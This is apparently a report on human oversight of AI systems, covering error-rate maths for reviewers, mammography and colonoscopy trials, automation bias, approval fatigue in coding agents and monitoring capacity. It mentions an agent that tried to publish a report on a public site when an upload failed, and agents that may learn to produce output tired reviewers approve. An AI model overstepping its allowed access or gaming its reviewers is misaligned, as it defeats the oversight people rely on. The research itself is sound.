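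Deferring to an expert can beat even the best possible classifier, because the expert may know something the model doesn't, as a receptionist would after speaking to the guest that morning. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) treats such extra knowledge as likely. The main practical obstacle is that few organisations have thousands of cases with both a person's decision and the right answer. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) proposes asking the expert only about the most useful cases. Its theory assumes that some model of the chosen kind could fit the data perfectly, which is rarely true. Other work, including *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), covers how to choose between several experts, such as a trainee and a consultant.

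Choosing the right cases for human review doesn't help if the reviewer then copies the AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions the model got right, but by only 5 points on questions it got wrong, and that smaller gain could have been chance. People who instead answered smaller parts of each question, without seeing the model's answers, did not show this pattern.

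### When review reduces errors

Suppose the AI errs at rate *e*. The reviewer corrects a share *s* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct outputs. After review, the errors that the reviewer missed make up *e*(1 − *s*) of all outputs, and the errors that the reviewer added make up (1 − *e*)*f*. The final error rate is

*e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review helps if this is lower than *e*, which means that the reviewer must remove more errors than they add: *es* > (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranging gives

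*s*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. As the AI improves, this number rises, so the reviewer has to be better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones.

A receptionist who reviews an AI's refund decisions might correct 60 per cent of its errors and wrongly overturn 2 per cent of its correct decisions, so that *s*/*f* is 30. If the AI errs 4 per cent of the time, 1,000 decisions include 40 errors. The receptionist corrects 24 and adds about 19, which leaves 35. If the hotel then buys a better system that makes only 5 errors in 1,000, the same receptionist corrects 3 and adds about 20. That leaves 22 errors, more than four times as many as the AI would have made alone.

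| AI's error rate | Smallest *s*/*f* at which review breaks even | Highest *f* the hotel can afford if *s* is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 20% |
| 10% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 4% | 24 | 2.5% |
| 0.5% | 199 | 0.3% |

A rule that selects which decisions a person reviews can help. Suppose the better system makes 50 errors in 10,000 decisions, and 20 of them are among the 200 decisions in which it has least confidence. The error rate in those 200 is 10 per cent, so the break-even ratio is only 9. A receptionist who reviews just those 200 corrects 12 errors and adds about 4, whereas reviewing all 10,000 would correct 30 and add 199.

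The formula treats missing an error and overturning a correct output as equally harmful. If missing an error is ten times as harmful, the ratio needed at an error rate of 0.5 per cent falls from 199 to about 20. The formula also assumes that overturning a wrong output produces a right one. That holds for a yes-or-no decision, but a reviewer who rejects a bad letter may write another bad letter. Using the same *s* and *f* for both systems assumes that the reviewer performs equally well with each. However, the errors left in a better system may be harder to spot, and a reviewer who rarely finds any may stop looking. Only experiments can show how large these effects are. The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time and any legal duty to have a reviewer.

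### Breast-cancer screening in Sweden

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested whether an AI system could select which examinations need a second reading. As Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists knew the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI could also mark suspicious areas, which the radiologists saw only after a first look at the unmarked images.

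Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman for further tests, although their instructions were to recall the riskiest 1 per cent unless the alarm was obviously false. The AI's score determined how many people read each examination, with a minimum of one. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each examination without AI.

An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, half of them in the AI group, showed that the scores sorted the examinations well. About 7 per cent of the AI group's examinations scored 10, and these accounted for 208 of the 244 cancers that the group's radiologists found. In the 30,464 examinations that scored 1 to 7, the radiologists found six cancers, or about one per 5,000 examinations.

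The full trial randomised 105,934 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main outcome, interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of the last one.

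| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000 women) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, but the uncertainty ranged from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial's acceptable limit was 20 per cent more, so the result showed that the AI procedure was acceptable on this measure, but not that it was better. Of the 76 extra cancers found, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Some of these would never have harmed the woman, although about half were high-grade. All the radiologists worked at one site,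 most had long experience, and they used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, so other programmes may get different results.

MASAI compared two whole procedures and had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added. The ScreenTrustCAD trial comes closer to showing this. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, an AI and one radiologist found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists did, and the AI alone found 2 per cent fewer than the two radiologists. Both results were good enough to count as "non-inferior".

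Screening also shows why it matters whether two kinds of error are assumed to be equally bad. In MASAI's interim analysis, radiologists recalled 440 women with scores of 1 to 9, and 36 of them had cancer. A missed cancer can be fatal, so it is worse than a needless recall, which leads to more tests and some anxious days. If the two were counted as equally bad, the 404 needless recalls would outweigh the 36 cancers found, and the programme would have done better not to read these examinations at all.

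Breast cancer screening suits human-in-the-loop review. Each examination is a separate case that ends in a clear decision, and a radiologist can take hours over it without harming the patient. Biopsies and cancer registries later reveal many of the mistakes, so the programme can check both the AI and its reviewers. However, the work is monotonous. Radiologists in programmes like Germany's read hundreds of examinations a week, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes, and most of those examinations show no sign of cancer. England began a much larger trial in November 2026, due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

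### Who judges first

A reviewer who starts from the AI's answer is more likely to repeat its mistakes, so the order of work affects how independent the review is. Either the AI or the person can go first, or the two can judge separately. In a survey of more than 100 studies that Scaraggi and colleagues cite, AI first and person first were the most common patterns.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared showing people the AI's assessment from the start with showing it after they had made their own. They gave 19 veterinary radiologists X-rays of 40 dogs and asked which of 33 findings each image showed. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's assessment alongside the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis, then saw the AI's assessment and could revise their own. When the AI flagged a finding, the AI-first group reported it 71 per cent of the time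 and the person-first group 65 per cent. For findings critical to the animal's health, the gap almost disappeared. The person-first group kept more independence but made little use of the advice, revising only 70 of 10,560 assessments, or about 5 per cent of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. The two groups took about the same time.

For the findings on which radiologists usually agree, the study gives rough values for the error formula. The AI-first group corrected 62 per cent of the AI's errors and overturned 4 per cent of its correct assessments, a ratio of about 16. The person-first group corrected 66 per cent and overturned 6 per cent, a ratio of 11. With so few radiologists, these differences may be noise, but they suggest that independence can fail to improve accuracy because the reviewer catches a few more errors but also rejects more correct assessments. Over all findings,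 the AI alone was right 94 per cent of the time and the two groups 91 and 90 per cent, judged against the majority view of other radiologists.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists who saw an AI's estimate moved about halfway towards it from the estimate they had made without it, and moved further under time pressure. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an earlier experiment on predicting risk. Making their own prediction before seeing the AI's seemed to improve people's overall level of reliance on the AI, but not necessarily their ability to tell when it was better than they were.

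The AI can lose its independence too. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomised 70 doctors to consult a version of GPT-4 before or after making their own diagnosis. The doctors scored 75 per cent before they had any AI help, 85 per cent with the AI first and 82 per cent with the AI second, though the difference between the last two could be chance. In the AI-second group, the doctors pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when it had not seen a doctor's answers. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a simple precaution with any model is to withhold the doctor's answer until the AI has given its own.

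Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge the same case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's answer. They simulated this with more than 41,000 existing human judgments from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

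The gain came from how each method settled disagreements. In every 100 cases, on average, the AI correctly contradicted the first person 21 times and wrongly contradicted them 13 times. People who received the AI's advice accepted it in about 7 of the 21 cases and resisted it in about 10 of the 13, so they were right 17 times. Independent tie-breakers sided with the AI in about 15 of the 21 and against it in about 6 of the 13, so they were right 21 times. The tie-breakers did worse than the advised people when the AI was wrong, probably because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. A hospital that mainly wants reviewers to catch the AI's errors might therefore reject the tie-breaker procedure, even though it makes fewer errors in total. The procedure also depends on people being good at the task by themselves. People were barely better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews,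 and there the procedure did worse than some forms of AI advice with explanations.

In MASAI, radiologists saw the AI's risk score before they looked at the images and its marks only afterwards. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to make them more cautious with high-risk images and quicker to clear low-risk ones. The share of false alarms was the same in both groups, although Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely on the AI too much over time. In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists did not see the AI's result while they read the images. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one ScreenTrustCAD procedure that used the AI as a third reader and sent any examination with a high enough AI score to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had seen anything wrong.

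## How often human reviewers catch the AI's errors

Reviewers vary widely in how many of an AI's errors they catch. In the X-ray experiment, veterinary radiologists corrected nearly two-thirds of them. In a much larger experiment with a coding agent, people caught about one dangerous command in seven. This is probably partly because the radiologists only had to judge the images, whereas the people using the agent were trying to get coding done. Reviewers also miss more when errors are rare and when they cannot see what they are approving. It is less clear whether people who work with AI lose the skill they need to correct it.

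### One dangerous command among many safe ones

A coding agent often pauses to ask whether it may run a command, such as one that installs a package or deletes a folder. The developer reads the command and allows or refuses it, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this kind of review in Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

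A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it would not run anything dangerous.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. An automated check, which Anthropic offers as a replacement for the prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

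| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers would not have added much protection either. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that got past the check, which would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. Testers might have done better if the check had passed them only a few doubtful commands, but the experiment did not include that setup.

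About 17 per cent of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session caught it. Among those who met it after 50 or more prompts, about 5 per cent did, while the check's catch rate stayed about the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people and don't show whether any one person got worse. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been clicking faster from the start.

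In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone is little evidence of how well they review, because most commands are safe and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. When the agent presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject it 39 per cent of the time, so they evidently read plans. But they may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, so 39 per cent is not the rate at which they catch errors. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have either used a mode that skips permission prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

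Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the results when it announced that the check would become the default. The testers worked in a practice environment, where deleting a folder did no harm, and developers may take more care with their own code. The error formula needs both the dangerous commands each side caught and the safe ones it wrongly blocked, but the comparison counts only the dangerous ones.

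Some evidence from real work supports this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But a model graded the sessions, and users who keep manual approval may do different work from those who don't.

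These limits make 13.6 per cent a poor estimate of how a developer would do on a project they care about, but they probably don't explain the whole gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent. Even so, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense if people pay more attention to a few important decisions than to hundreds of small ones.

### Why reviewers miss errors

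Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In a commission error, they follow the machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. A receptionist makes an omission error by overlooking a furious email that the system didn't flag, and a commission error by approving a refund the system recommends when the guest's message declining it is on the screen. Experts make both kinds of error. Training helps somewhat, but studies have found automation bias even in people explicitly told to verify the machine's output.

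Approval fatigue comes from repetition and can affect even someone who distrusts the machine. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, an exploratory study of developers (2026), cites research showing that people often do not understand permission prompts and pay less attention to warnings they have seen many times. Anthropic's experiment can't separate approval fatigue from automation bias, because a tester who clicks "allow" may trust the agent or may have stopped reading.

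Rare errors make both problems worse. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Requiring reviewers to click something may not keep them attentive. Plant managers had tried making operators write down instrument readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

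Approval prompts sometimes lack the information a reviewer needs to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, which even an attentive developer could not tell from the prompt. Because all the reports involve damage, they show how review fails but not how often.

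A reviewer may also be blamed for errors they have little power to prevent. Green describes how police in Detroit arrested a Black man solely because of a wrong facial-recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong about 96 per cent of the time. The investigators could have checked more, but the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, and the people operating it could not change that. A receptionist is in a similar position if the hotel blames them for bad refunds but won't let them slow the queue or ask for the system to be fixed.

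### Losing the skill to intervene

Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants in which automatic controllers did the routine work and an operator took over when something went wrong. Designers automated these plants partly because they thought people were unreliable, but left operators to do whatever the designers could not automate, including handling emergencies.

Skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots one way and then the other. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. They must also take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than usual. Their knowledge of the process fades too, and they lack a feel for its current state. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive up to half an hour before their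 shift to get that feel.

The first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, but Bainbridge worried about later generations who would lack that experience. The most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, might therefore require the most spending on training.

Her argument fits monitors best, but reviewers also lose practice if they read drafts all day and never write one. It also raises a problem for review in general, because a company installs a machine that makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". That seems too strong when the reviewer has something to check against. A receptionist can compare a refund with the booking, even if the system calculates refunds much faster. A judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend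 has nothing to check it against and can only make another prediction.

### The colonoscopy studies

Some of the most discussed evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

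Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. In their main analysis, the researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

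Before AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). After it was introduced, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent) when working without it. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

But this was an observational before-and-after comparison, and other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), suggested that the extra workload might explain the fall.

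The AI-assisted procedures give another reason for doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced, although the difference could be due to chance. Randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may have exaggerated the benefit because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without AI. A simpler explanation is that something else lowered detection both with and without AI. The study cannot show which explanation is right.

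Later studies have not confirmed the loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this rate was 31.9 per cent before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent. After adjustment, neither group was clearly better or worse at the end than at the start.

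Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the AI had gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss might therefore be temporary. However, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) also tested doctors who were still using AI for some procedures. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, they analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a Japanese centre where half the rooms had AI, and found that detection without AI did not decline.

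Neither study rules out a loss of skill. Doctors normally improve with experience, which could hide a small decline over two or three years, and some of the less experienced Norwegians did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. The Japanese researchers wrote in their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that studies of the question differ too much for definitive conclusions. Training with AI may not harm skill either. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with it did better in later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors.

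*Augmentation or erosion*, a recent review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish colonoscopy study, which its own researchers call hypothesis-generating. Bainbridge's argument remains plausible, but this evidence for it is weak.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Governments often require a person to oversee an algorithm because they do not fully trust it. Green examined 41 policies from around the world and argued that this reasoning is backwards. Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and 7 ask for "meaningful" human involvement.

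The first kind, which includes the EU's data protection regulation, invites humanwashing. The second kind assumes that people use their discretion well, but they often do not. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. None of the policies of the third kind defines "meaningful". Several suggest that reviewers should understand the algorithm, yet in some experiments explanations made people more willing to follow wrong advice.

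Green's second argument is that these policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. In the clearest example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court doubted the score's accuracy and fairness, so it relied on judges to use discretion. It then upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score is only useful if it can change a sentence, and then the doubts about its accuracy still matter.

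Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then get public approval before using it. If the algorithm was too poor to trust, the agency would have to improve it or do without it. Green does not want agencies simply to remove the human and let the algorithm decide.

The evidence on reviewers is more mixed than the argument might suggest. Green mentions child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the Swedish mammography trial later showed that keeping radiologists in the loop could work well. But the trial is also the kind of evidence that Green wants agencies to produce. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because nobody knows how many agencies would have abandoned a bad algorithm if they could not have assigned a person to oversee it. The Wisconsin case supports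 the claim well, since the court made judicial discretion a condition of using the score.

### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the way developers build AI agents makes this worse.

A person using an agent has to pursue their own goal, approve actions, follow a plan that may change, and foresee what each step could break. The agent also produces reasoning, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. People cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced developers may trust that the agent will do what its plan says, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. As they hand over more work, they also get less practice in the skills they need to spot mistakes.

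Training on people's approvals could then reinforce the problem, because an agent may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential feedback loop but have not measured it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a running plan. They say better explanations and logs would help but not solve the problem, since reading them takes the same attention that long sessions use up.

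The evidence is stronger for a short-term decline in how well people review than for a lasting one. Anthropic's results fit the idea that people review worse as prompts pile up. The evidence for a lasting decline comes largely from people's own reports and from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. Such a decline is hard to establish even in colonoscopy, where doctors count what they find in every patient. *From Delegation to Action Approval* also cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than beginners but interrupted the agent more often too. Some of them may have stopped approving each step so they could watch for the steps that mattered.

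### What might make review work better

One remedy is to ask for fewer and larger decisions. An agent could finish a sensible unit of work and show all its changes together, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. This suits edits that the developer can undo, but irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, still need approval beforehand. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for treating a reviewer's attention as a limited budget, but tests this only with models of reviewers, not with people. It also shows why choosing what to escalate is difficult. When people labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The different rejection rates for plans and single commands are encouraging, but nobody in Anthropic's experiment had to find a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

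Reviewers also need evidence that does not come from the AI they are reviewing. Before a developer approves a command, the file system, rather than the agent, could list the files the command would delete. This would address the uninformative prompts, though it still needs testing with real reviewers. Researchers have tested the related idea of having people make their own judgment first. Green cites experiments in which this helped, but in the X-ray study it made people's judgments more independent without clearly improving their accuracy. Judging first also takes effort, and Mitchell and colleagues note that users may dislike systems that stop them relying too much on AI.

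An employer can measure how well review works by planting test cases. A hotel might slip one wrong refund a day into the receptionist's queue and count how many the receptionist catches. Twenty days would give only a rough estimate. If the receptionist caught 12 of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed cases to trigger a break, a change of task or more training, but warn that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance. Bainbridge warned against artificially making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. The hotel could reduce that risk by revealing each planted refund straight after the receptionist's decision. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted cases can measure how well review works, but it did not test whether they improve it.

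Practice without AI is the remedy that follows most directly from Bainbridge, who proposed that operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift or train on a simulator. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, recommended scheduled periods with the AI off and separate audits of doctors' work with and without it. No trial has established how much practice is enough. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did 47 per cent of their colonoscopies without it. If AI did cause the fall in detection, that much practice did not prevent it.

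Automated checks before human review have the strongest test result, at least for dangerous commands. They don't get tired, and they can leave people with fewer cases to read. No one has tested how well people handle those cases, which will include the ones the check found hardest. The check also changes the developer's role. When it lets most commands run without human approval, the developer is no longer in the loop for them and can only watch the agent and stop it.

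## Human-on-the-loop: watching a running system and stepping in

A person monitoring an AI system can prevent harm only by noticing a mistake, understanding it and stopping it before the damage becomes permanent. They may have hours to stop a refund that leaves the bank in the evening, but no time to stop an email that arrives in a second. The job gets harder as one person watches more systems. It may also get harder as the systems improve, because people who rarely have to act tend to know less about what is going on. Much of the current evidence comes from coding agents, whose experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often.

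### The monitoring cycle

Suppose the hotel's AI system answers guests and pays refunds by itself while the receptionist watches. The work goes through seven steps.

1. The receptionist sets goals and limits, such as a maximum refund of 200 euros. Limits hold even when nobody is watching, so they matter most at night.
2. The system acts without waiting for approval.
3. Signals reach the receptionist, such as an alert, a log entry or an angry phone call. If a mistake produces no signal, even an attentive receptionist will miss it.
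4. The receptionist notices the signal, if it stands out from all the harmless ones.
5. The receptionist works out what has happened. An alert about an "unusual payment" still leaves them to find the booking and read the emails.
6. The receptionist intervenes by correcting one action, giving new instructions or stopping the system. Stopping can cause trouble too, for example if the system has cancelled a guest's old room but not yet booked the new one.
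7. The receptionist hands control back. The system then needs to know what changed in the meantime. If the receptionist has repaid a guest by hand but the request still looks open, the system may pay again.

Monitoring works only if

*time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm cannot be undone*

The clock starts when the AI makes the mistake, so a slow alert adds to the time to notice.

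Suppose that at 2 p.m. the system issues a guest's 180-euro refund twice, and the bank sends the hotel's payments at 6 p.m. The receptionist is checking in a coach party and sees the alert 40 minutes later. Comparing it with the booking takes 10 minutes and cancelling the second payment takes 2, so the error is fixed after 52 minutes, well within the four hours available.

Suppose the system emails one guest's bill, including a home address, to another guest. The receptionist would again need 52 minutes, but the bill would arrive within seconds, too soon for even a faster receptionist to stop it. The hotel could hold every email with an attachment for two hours, which would give the receptionist time to stop a mistaken one. It could also require the receptionist to approve those emails, which would put the receptionist in the loop, or stop the system from sending attachments at all.

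The condition has to hold for slow cases as well as typical ones. If the receptionist goes home at five, nobody is there to cancel a double refund made at 5:15 before it leaves the bank at six.

Anthropic describes a real case in which one of its agents could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt. If the report had been published, a person who noticed a few minutes later could have deleted the page, but not any copies that other people had made.

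Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by customers' agents, and a model classified only 0.8 per cent of them as irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 250 actions a day would take about two that nobody can undo. Reversible actions can also become permanent if the monitor responds too slowly, as when an agent deletes a file and the last backup expires a month later.

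### How many systems one person can watch

Roboticists have a formula for this, called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it going again. One robot therefore takes up this share of a person's attention:

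*interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)*

Fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into one person's time:

*fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

Suppose a hotel chain has one person watching the email systems of several hotels. Each system runs well for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention. The formula gives 20/4 + 1, or six systems.

But six systems that each need 4 minutes in every 24 take up all 24 minutes, which leaves the monitor no time for a phone call or a problem that takes 8 minutes. Even without interruptions, the formula works only if the systems need help in turn. In practice two or three will sometimes need it at once, and all but one have to wait. The table shows what a standard queueing model gives if both times vary randomly around their averages.

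| Systems watched | Average wait for attention | Systems running well, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 minutes | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.6 minutes | 3.0 |
| 6 | 5.7 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 10.4 minutes | 4.7 |

With perfect timing, five of the six systems would be running at any moment while the monitor dealt with the sixth, but with random timing only four are. Adding two more systems nearly doubles the wait and raises the number running by less than one.

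How much the wait matters depends on what a system does in the meantime. If it stops, the hotel loses only time, but if it keeps making mistakes, the wait counts towards the time to notice them. Suppose mistakes become permanent after ten minutes. With six systems, the average wait plus the 4 minutes of attention comes to 9.7 minutes, and many interventions would be too late. With four systems, the total is 6.6 minutes, which leaves some margin.

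The real number is lower for other reasons too. Olsen and Goodrich point out that interaction time grows with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each was doing. If that adds one minute per visit, the formula gives five systems instead of six. People who don't trust a robot also step in sooner than they need to, which shortens its neglect time. Interaction is also hard to time because it is mostly thinking. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, therefore measure how many robots a person can keep active, then use the formula to work out the interaction effort.

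The formula is more useful for comparing designs than for setting staffing levels. In the hotel chain, either halving the interaction time to 2 minutes or doubling the neglect time to 40 minutes raises fan-out to 11. A clearer screen might shorten the interaction time, but lengthening the neglect time usually requires giving the system more autonomy, which may leave the monitor less prepared when something goes wrong.

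### The out-of-the-loop performance problem

People who have been watching a machine do a task are often worse at taking it over than people who have been doing it themselves. One cause is the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge. Another is poor situation awareness, which means not knowing what is happening now or what is likely to happen next. A receptionist who has written the afternoon's emails already knows that the lift is broken and which guests are angry about it, while one who has only watched them being sent may have to read back through thirty messages to find out. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task and found that people with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the automation failed.

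It may be better to leave the person with part of the work. According to *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, Kaber and Endsley found that performance was best at low to intermediate levels of automation. Higher levels made it harder to recover from failures, and fully manual control also hurt performance. In one of the best arrangements, the person and the machine shared the monitoring and planning, and the person made the final decision.

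*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while the machine worked properly, but made performance worse when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

Researchers disagree about whether the effect holds outside the laboratory. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested it with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that weaknesses in the simulation and the measures limited what the study could show. Jamieson and Skraaning answered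 each criticism in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and remained sceptical that the effect holds in complex work.

A later experiment, also using a simplified task, supports the effect. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), people managed simulated air traffic with automation that sometimes failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft. Those with less automation resolved the missed conflicts faster.

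It is unclear which of these findings applies to someone watching AI agents. Software engineers are experts, like the plant operators, but they may be watching an agent change code they have never read. Even if the trade-off is real, more automation can be the better choice when failures are rare or mild, because its benefits come every day. Better displays may also reduce the trade-off. NASA training slides recommend making the automation's workings visible so that the operator keeps up with the situation.

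### Experienced users of coding agents

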